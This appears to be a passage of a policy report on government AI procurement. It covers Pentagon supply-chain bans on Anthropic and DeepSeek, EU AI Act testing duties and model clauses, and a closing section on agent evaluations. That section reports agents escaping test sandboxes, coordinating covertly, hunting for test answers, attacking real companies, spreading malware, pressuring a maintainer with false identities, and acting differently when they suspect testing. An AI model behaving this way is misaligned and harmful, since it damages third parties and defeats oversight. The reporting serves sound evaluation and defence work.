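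Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had already criticised Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker one for saying that the supplier might commit sabotage.

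Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the appeals court was wrong to rely on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

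The petition still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won against the government-wide order and the section 3252 designation, but the designation under the 2018 act still keeps Claude out of defence work.

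### What contractors have to do

The integrator that sells the department a truck repair assistant would face different duties under each measure.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What the integrator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (DeepSeek) | In force | Use no DeepSeek or High Flyer AI in work for the department |
| Hegseth's post of February 27 (Anthropic) | Ruled unlawful in August | Would have had to end all business with Anthropic, even for civilian products |
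| Section 3252 designation (Anthropic) | Ruled unlawful in August | Would have had to keep Anthropic out of national security systems |
| Designation under the 2018 act (Anthropic) | Upheld in September; rehearing requested | Use no Claude models in work for the department |

Section 1532 applies even when the model is inside another product. The integrator would break the law by using a DeepSeek model even if it downloaded the model, ran it on an American company's servers and sent nothing to China. If its assistant relied on Claude, the integrator would have to replace Claude in the version it sells to the department, then adjust the assistant's instructions and repeat its tests. It could keep Claude in a version for commercial trucking firms.

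The integrator also has to know which AI models its suppliers use. The law firm Freshfields compares section 1532 to the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment and warns that contractors must investigate an AI product's origins and ownership. Section 1532 doesn't mention subcontractors, so a careful prime contractor would write the ban into its subcontracts. Open models are harder to trace, because a startup can retrain a DeepSeek model and sell it under a new name. The law bars "successor" AI but doesn't specify whether that includes another company's modified copy. The safest course is to ask every supplier for a signed statement naming the model its product is based on.

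The rules for past use are even less clear. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" because they had no clear guidance on products containing work Claude had helped produce. If a programmer used Claude to write part of the repair assistant last year, Anthropic can't alter that code now, so the department's worry about poisoned updates is little reason to rewrite it. The code may still contain ordinary errors, which testing should find.

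### What exclusion achieves and what it costs

Barring a supplier can protect against faults that tests are bad at finding, such as one planted to appear only when a request contains a particular serial number. A government that believes a hostile state controls a developer may sensibly refuse its model even if it passes every test. A contracting officer can also check a company's name much faster than a laboratory can test the company's latest model.

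This reasoning supports the DeepSeek ban better than the Anthropic designation. Congress put China on the list of countries whose companies might warrant exclusion, and a company based there may have to obey a government that is a military rival of the United States. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic. The government's other actions made that distrust hard to believe. After the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports in the court record said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The appeals court was still willing to leave the judgement to the department, because it considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's job.

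The department loses little capability by barring DeepSeek, since better American models are available, though it may give up some savings. The effect of losing Anthropic is harder to measure. The department had praised Claude and has other suppliers, but a buyer with fewer suppliers has less bargaining power and fewer products to compare. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. It made these predictions as a litigant, before anyone could see the full effects. One of its partners did switch to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

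The department may also lose evidence about models' limits. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was such evidence, and a buyer should want to hear it. If suppliers learn that stating such limits publicly can get them barred, some will say less. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. The department could have used the warning and still refused the restriction. For example, a contract could require the supplier to list the uses for which it considers the model unreliable, and leave the department to test the model for those uses and decide whether to allow them. This wouldn't have satisfied Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, but the department could then have given the contract to a company that accepted its terms. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law,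 points out that the department invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

Contractors can plan around section 1532 because it names the companies it bars. They had much less warning about Anthropic, which went from cleared to barred in less than a week. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. An integrator can reduce the damage by building its product to work with two developers' models and keeping a set of tests it can run on both. If the government bars one model, the integrator will already know how well the other performs tasks such as reading a maintenance manual.

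## The EU AI Act and model contract clauses for public buyers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, will place the main legal duty to test a high-risk AI system on the company that sells it. A European city that buys an AI tool for deciding benefit claims will be able to rely on the seller's tests and on the seller's declaration that the tool complies with the law, whereas a US agency must test a similar tool itself under OMB's rules. Most of the parts of the Act that concern public buyers don't apply until December 2027, so for now the testing a buyer gets depends mainly on its contract.

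The Act divides duties between "providers" and "deployers". According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. When a city buys from an integrator, the integrator is normally the provider and the city is the deployer. The definition of an AI system covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which is broad enough to include agents.

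### Which public uses are high-risk

The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The others fall into eight areas listed in Annex III, including hiring, policing, border control and public benefits. Point 5(a) of the annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to *Recital 58* on the same site, these systems are included because applicants typically depend on this help and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

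The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's claim as high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt as a narrow procedural tool. A system that summarises medical reports is also exempt, provided the caseworker has to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That requirement is hard to enforce when caseworkers are busy.

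The Commission addressed the same subject in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May. Consultation on the draft ran until June 23, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). A provider that decides its product is exempt must document its reasoning before selling the product, and must register the product in an EU database. The provider makes the initial decision, but national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

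### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act sets out whether the provider does the assessment itself or uses a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
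|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, including benefits, hiring and policing | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, does the assessment in place of a notified body. The Act doesn't require an outside check before the sale of most systems that a city or benefits agency would buy.

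A provider that assesses itself follows the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development of the system match the documentation. In these steps, the provider mostly reviews its own records. Before this, article 9 requires it to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. The Act sets no common pass mark, so a provider could choose an easy threshold, meet it, and document the result accurately.

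The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An integrator that replaces the language model inside its product will usually judge for itself whether the change affects compliance. This creates the same risk as FedRAMP's rules on changes, that a city may get a model that behaves differently without anyone reassessing the product.

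### What the public buyer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the deployer, in this case the public buyer. The buyer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. If the buyer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

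Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, which the American minimum practices don't require. The American practices are stricter on testing. Article 26 makes the buyer responsible for the quality of any data it feeds into the system, but doesn't require the buyer to test the system on its own cases before use.

Public bodies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III systems. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Under Article 27 of the Act, the assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to the regulator on a standard form. It doesn't have to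 wait for approval, and in similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or one the provider did.

This assessment could expose a bad plan, for instance if nobody can say who will handle complaints, but it can't measure how often the system is wrong. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examine whether the assessment protects people adequately, and argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies. They pay particular attention to people who face several disadvantages at once. For example, a city that checked results for women and for disabled people separately could miss a problem that affects only disabled women.

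*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Law and Technology, argues that article 27 is a minimum standard, so member states can require a more rigorous examination before a public body uses a system. They cannot add to the duties of providers, which are the same across the EU so that products can cross borders. If the argument is right, a country could require its cities to test systems more rigorously, but could not require more from the companies that sell to them.

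### The dates after the digital omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI took effect a week earlier and postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their regulators and assessment arrangements in time.

| Systems | When the high-risk rules apply |
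|---|---|
| Annex III systems, including those for public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market before those dates | After a significant change in design, or by August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The grace period in the last row applies to the product rather than each purchase, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without a conformity assessment. A city could therefore buy a benefits system in 2029 that nobody had assessed under the Act, and use it legally until August 2030. To avoid this, a city can make the assessment a condition of the contract.

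### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it applies to a private contractor as well as an army. For example, the Act does not cover software that finds tanks in drone video while only the army uses it, but it would cover police use of the same software to follow suspects.

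Recital 24 of the Act explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The review considers, for example, whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is hard to judge without tests. But it applies only to weapons and methods of warfare, and states rarely publish the results. Testing of a defence ministry's logistics or personnel software depends on national rules, such as JSP 936 in Britain.

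### Duties along the supply chain

The company that sells an AI product often doesn't control the model inside it. GSA faced this problem with its flow-down clause, and the EU AI Act tries to solve it. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it (European Commission, *Article 25*). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

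Article 25(4) places the duty on both companies by law, whereas GSA's clause binds a supplier only if the supplier accepts it. The omnibus also made breaches of the article punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A small integrator can therefore tell a large developer that both of them need an agreement. The developer still has most of the bargaining power over its contents, because the Act doesn't list specific tests or documents. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which the integrator could cite in negotiations.

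Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement requirement, but developers of general-purpose AI models are not. A firm that uses an open-source program to scan documents needs no agreement with its developers. If the firm downloads an open language model, it apparently does need an agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the firm is using it. The licence and published documentation might together count as a written agreement, but the Act leaves this unclear.

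*Article 53* separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the minimum information, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, input formats and the origin of its training data. The list doesn't include test results, so an integrator that wants them should ask for them in its article 25(4) agreement. Free and open-source models are largely exempt, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk.

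An integrator that doesn't get the information can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on July 31. The channel gives a small firm more leverage than GSA's clause does.

A public body can also become a provider by accident. Under article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a city's housing staff paste applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank them, the city would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and have to complete a conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documents and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk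 system. A city should check which uses its office software suppliers exclude before its staff start experimenting.

### The EU model clauses

A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written contract terms that cities and agencies can attach to an AI purchase. The group released the first edition in September 2023 and replaced it on March 5, 2025. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes the new edition, which has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the clauses are non-binding. The updated document says it is a work in progress and doesn't reflect an official position of the Commission.

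The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), turns many of the Act's requirements into contractual duties. A buyer can use it today to hold suppliers to these requirements, which the law won't impose until December 2027.

Its terms on testing go a little further than the Act. The supplier must test the system before delivery against predefined metrics and thresholds, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. For a benefits office, this could mean a trial with its real rulebook, software and staff. The required level of accuracy goes in an annex, which the template leaves blank. The buyer has to fill it in carefully to get a standard it can enforce, because a phrase like "state of the art" commits the supplier to almost nothing. The clauses also let the supplier judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable.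 A cautious buyer would change that, since its residents bear the risks.

The supplier must hand over technical documentation that lets the buyer or a third party check compliance. The documentation includes signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups of people, and a description of any pre-trained models from other companies, with their licence terms. Real-time access to logs is optional, as is a duty to help explain individual decisions, which can extend to source code and training data.

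The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. It can use an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its offices and publish the conclusions. If the audit finds a breach, the supplier must correct it by a reasonable deadline or be in default. The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs. A small town might never use this right because of the expense. Towns that use the same product could share one audit, and towns that paid nothing could benefit from any published conclusions.

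The clauses are weakest on the supply chain. They don't require the supplier to pass its obligations on to subcontractors, who are mentioned only in a drafting note about data. The note assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data used to develop the system, but an integrator that licenses a commercial language model rarely does. The buyer could limit such a supplier's promise of representative, accurate data to the data it controls, and ask for a copy of its agreement with the model's developer to cover the rest.

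The light version covers many of the same subjects, including transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*). It suits a tool such as a chatbot that tells residents when the library opens. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, warned that, with the 2023 edition, a buyer who starts from the light version without knowing the full one risks leaving out protections it needs. He also stresses in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the clauses are not a complete contract.

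The EU clauses cover AI systems that the supplier delivers. They would not apply to a consultant who drafts a report on housing policy with a chatbot. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that also give the buyer a say over AI that a seller uses while performing a service. GSA left most such uses out of its clause. A European buyer could add a term like Australia's in a sentence or two.

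### A system that ranks applicants for social housing

Suppose a city has 1,000 applicants for 40 flats and buys a system to rank them by urgency. An integrator built the system on a large developer's language model, which reads applicants' letters and doctors' notes. The product first went on sale in 2028, so the grace period doesn't apply. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems expressly include this kind, even if an official makes the final decision.

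| Who | What they must do before the city uses the system |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Give the integrator information on the model's capabilities and limits, and agree in writing what other help it will provide |
| Integrator (provider) | Test the system, write the technical documentation and instructions, assess conformity, sign the declaration and register the system |
| City (deployer) | Check the registration, train and assign staff to oversee the system, assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify the regulator |

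The city must also arrange to tell applicants about the system. Nobody outside these three organisations has to examine it before it starts ranking people.

The integrator could meet every requirement and still supply a poor system, depending on the metric it chose. Suppose it correctly reports that the system puts 99.9% of pairs of applicants in the right order. With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs. If the system put the most urgent family 500th instead of first and ranked everyone else perfectly, only 499 pairs, or 0.1%, would be wrong, but the family would have no chance of a flat.

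Smaller errors can matter as well. If the system swapped the applicants who should rank 31st to 40th with those who should rank 41st to 50th, it would get 100 pairs wrong, or 0.02%, but ten of the 40 flats would go to the wrong households.

With the model clauses, the city can choose better metrics and write them into the accuracy annex. It might require the system to place at least 38 of the 40 most urgent households in the top 40, and none of them below 60th. It could then have the integrator run the system on last year's applications, in the city's own offices. Where the city's rules award fixed points, such as for overcrowding, staff can calculate the correct order. For matters of judgement, such as the severity of an illness, experienced housing officers can rank the cases without seeing the system's answers. The city should also compare the system with a simple points formula, because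 it doesn't need the AI if the formula does as well.

### Paper assurances and real tests

Under this arrangement, a buyer can collect a declaration, a registration number and a completed impact assessment without anyone independent having tested the product. The clauses could fill this gap, but they are optional, and so are some of their most useful terms. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the 2025 update "really minor" and found that the commentary gives buyers little help in putting the clauses into practice or fitting them into the rest of a contract. The blank accuracy annex supports his complaint, because setting the right threshold is what a city without technical staff is least able to do alone.

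Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the provider knows the system best and risks a large fine if its declaration is wrong. Regulators can demand the documentation later, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through them. The EU had to postpone the rules partly because the assessment arrangements weren't ready, so requiring outside assessment for every Annex III system would have created a long queue. If self-assessment works badly, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas without a new law, after considering whether there are enough assessors. These are fair points, but fines and investigations mostly come after people have been harmed, and a family that loses a flat because of a bad ranking is unlikely to get it back.

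Law firms have found the clauses useful as a starting point, and Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* calls them a helpful reference for both public bodies and private companies. The European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses* offered the 2023 edition for voluntary use and told buyers to adapt it to each purchase, which reasonably answers the criticism that the template is incomplete. But there seems to be little public evidence of how purchases that used the clauses turned out, so it is unclear whether they lead to better systems.

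Dutch experience with public algorithms suggests that the worry about paperwork is justified. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using, and only three met all its basic requirements. Amsterdam, whose own contract clauses were a model for the EU's, later built a system to select welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted experts and corrected a bias it found during development. When it tried the system on real applications in 2023, different biases appeared and the system did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. Neither the Act nor the model clauses require a buyer to run a live pilot like this one.

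## What tests of AI agents found, and what went wrong in them

Amsterdam found the faults in its welfare system by running it on real applications. Agents need realistic trials even more, because an agent can act on its mistakes before anyone sees them. The most detailed public results from 2026 come from hacking tests. Agents broke into a well-defended simulated network, and in several other tests they broke into real companies' systems.

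### How an agent test works

In a question-and-answer test, the tester sends the model a question and compares the reply with an answer key, but testing an agent also requires an environment for it to work in. To test the payments office's agent, for example, the tester could copy the office's inbox, supplier database and payment software, then ask the agent to deal with a morning's email. The agent reads a message, looks up the supplier, reads the result and chooses its next action. It might repeat this process 50 times before it finishes.

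The tester then scores what the agent did. A script can check whether the right bank account changed, whether any other record changed, and whether the agent sent emails it had no reason to send.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without error about 82% of the time, but 50 steps only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 50 steps without error nine times out of ten, it would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

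The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, runs many of its agent tests on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks, built by experts, where an agent must carry out a whole attack from first access onward. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six. If every step had to succeed the first time, the success rates per step would be about 96.3% and 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the number of completed attacks.

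Real agents are more reliable than the formula predicts because they notice and correct some of their errors. But an agent that misreads its instructions at step three may carry out the next 47 steps correctly and still do the wrong job.

The same success rate can also be high enough for one use and too low for another. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time gives an attacker about a 94% chance of getting in at least once in three attempts, but gives a payments office only a 22% chance of getting three tasks in a row right. A buyer should therefore ask how long the tasks in a supplier's tests were, and whether the reported score is the average of all runs or the best of several.

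### Britain's hardest simulated network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a weak route for the agent to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

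Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%, but even that rate would give defenders little protection, because an attacker could try again for about another $168.

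The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

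In other tests, these models failed many of the challenges. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

The setup error made Zero Energy too easy as a test of an outside attacker, but more relevant to an agency that wants to install an agent on its own network. Such an agent starts inside the network and usually has a password too. Zero Energy strengthens the case for limiting what an agent can reach in case someone hijacks it, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would attack an office while doing routine work for it, such as sorting invoices.

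The result also matters to agencies that buy no AI, since attackers can use such models against them. Britain's cyber security centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

### How often planted instructions work

Hijacking is the most likely way for a stranger to make an office's AI agent act against the office. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US centre now called CAISI, describes experiments on this. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does routine jobs with email, files, travel bookings or bank accounts. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out instructions planted in the material it works with.

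The centre tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. The centre and red teamers from its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this agent, and the best worked 81% of the time. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would have thought the agent far safer than it was.

Repetition also helped the attackers, raising the average success rate from 57% to 80% when the centre tried each attack 25 times. The attacker's goals differed in difficulty, which kept the average from getting close to 100%, as it would have if every attempt had an independent 57% chance. Some goals were almost never achieved, however often the testers tried, so an office needs separate results for the outcomes it fears most, such as an agent sending out claimants' files.

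Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. But the difference between the rates for old and new attacks should make a buyer cautious about any hijacking score based on published attacks, including the centre's later results for the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Developers can train their models to resist published attacks, but a real attacker can invent new ones and email the same office every day. A payments office should have a red team attack its own agent, allow repeated attempts, and count the agent as hijacked if any attempt works.

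### Tests that reached real companies

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards in hacking tests to find out what it could do without them. This is safe only if the agent can't harm anything real. In summer 2026, several testers found that their agents had been attacking outside systems.

| Test | How agents reached the internet | How the testers found out |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic models | A misconfiguration left the connection open | Anthropic searched old records in July and August; the earliest case dated from January |
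| OpenAI's internal tests | Agents broke through a server that supplied software | A security alert on July 19, eight days after agents first got into the production systems of Hugging Face |
| AISI's tests of several developers' models | AISI allowed access so that agents could download tools | A security alert on July 28, three days after the behaviour began |

After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, days before the White House completed its unpublished framework for testing frontier models. In each incident, the agent had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The prompt incorrectly stated that the agent had no internet access, and it set no limits on where the agent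 could look.

In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by then, and neither had noticed anything.

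The first search had missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents more a failure of the test setup than of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring,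 because that model kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in about 30%. A developer's tests may not cover the situation in which its agent will fail, so a buyer should add cases from its own work, including some that the agent can't complete without breaking a rule.

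### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents had less help from the test setup. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal server that was connected to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet.

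They also used the server to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work alone. They shared credentials, divided up the work and looked for the test's answers on outside sites. The search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

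The choice of tasks contributed to the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

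OpenAI could have stopped the test much earlier. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the agents under test and their message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue, and it ran until July 4, when the agents' activity took the server down. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

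Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the June decision, which an agency with its own monitoring staff could learn the most from.

The incident is relevant to government buyers because GPT-5.6 models became available for government work the following month. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test that are included in its released products, and it concluded in its technical report that these would have detected the activity as unsafe. An integrator that connects to the model in a different way may not include all of these safeguards, so the agency should test the assembled product and have the contract name the ones that must stay on.

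### AISI's own incident and other cases

AISI's *Incident Report* shows that an experienced government tester can make similar mistakes. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so these aren't clean failure rates.

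In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them how they could use it. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior. Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring flagged an agent's use of an anonymity network, and AISI then shut everything down within about an hour.

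OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, again because a fictional target shared the site's name. Two competing developers had bought tests from Irregular, and both had trouble with its test environment. A buyer comparing their results should ask who ran the tests, since reports from the same test company can share an error. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

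Before an agency tests an agent, one of its technicians should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, since the supplier may be wrong that it is sealed. The agent's instructions should list the systems it may use and allow it to report that a task is impossible. Someone with the authority to stop the trial should watch it live. A benefits office's trial is unlikely to involve hacking, but an agent with access to a working email account could still write to real claimants.

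A person or program monitoring an agent should check its actions as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors that read the reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour.

### Agents that suspect a test

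A trial is a good guide to an agent's later behaviour only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside one for ordinary work, because a model that suspected a test just as often while sorting real invoices would have no reason to treat the two differently.

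Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the audits' good results.

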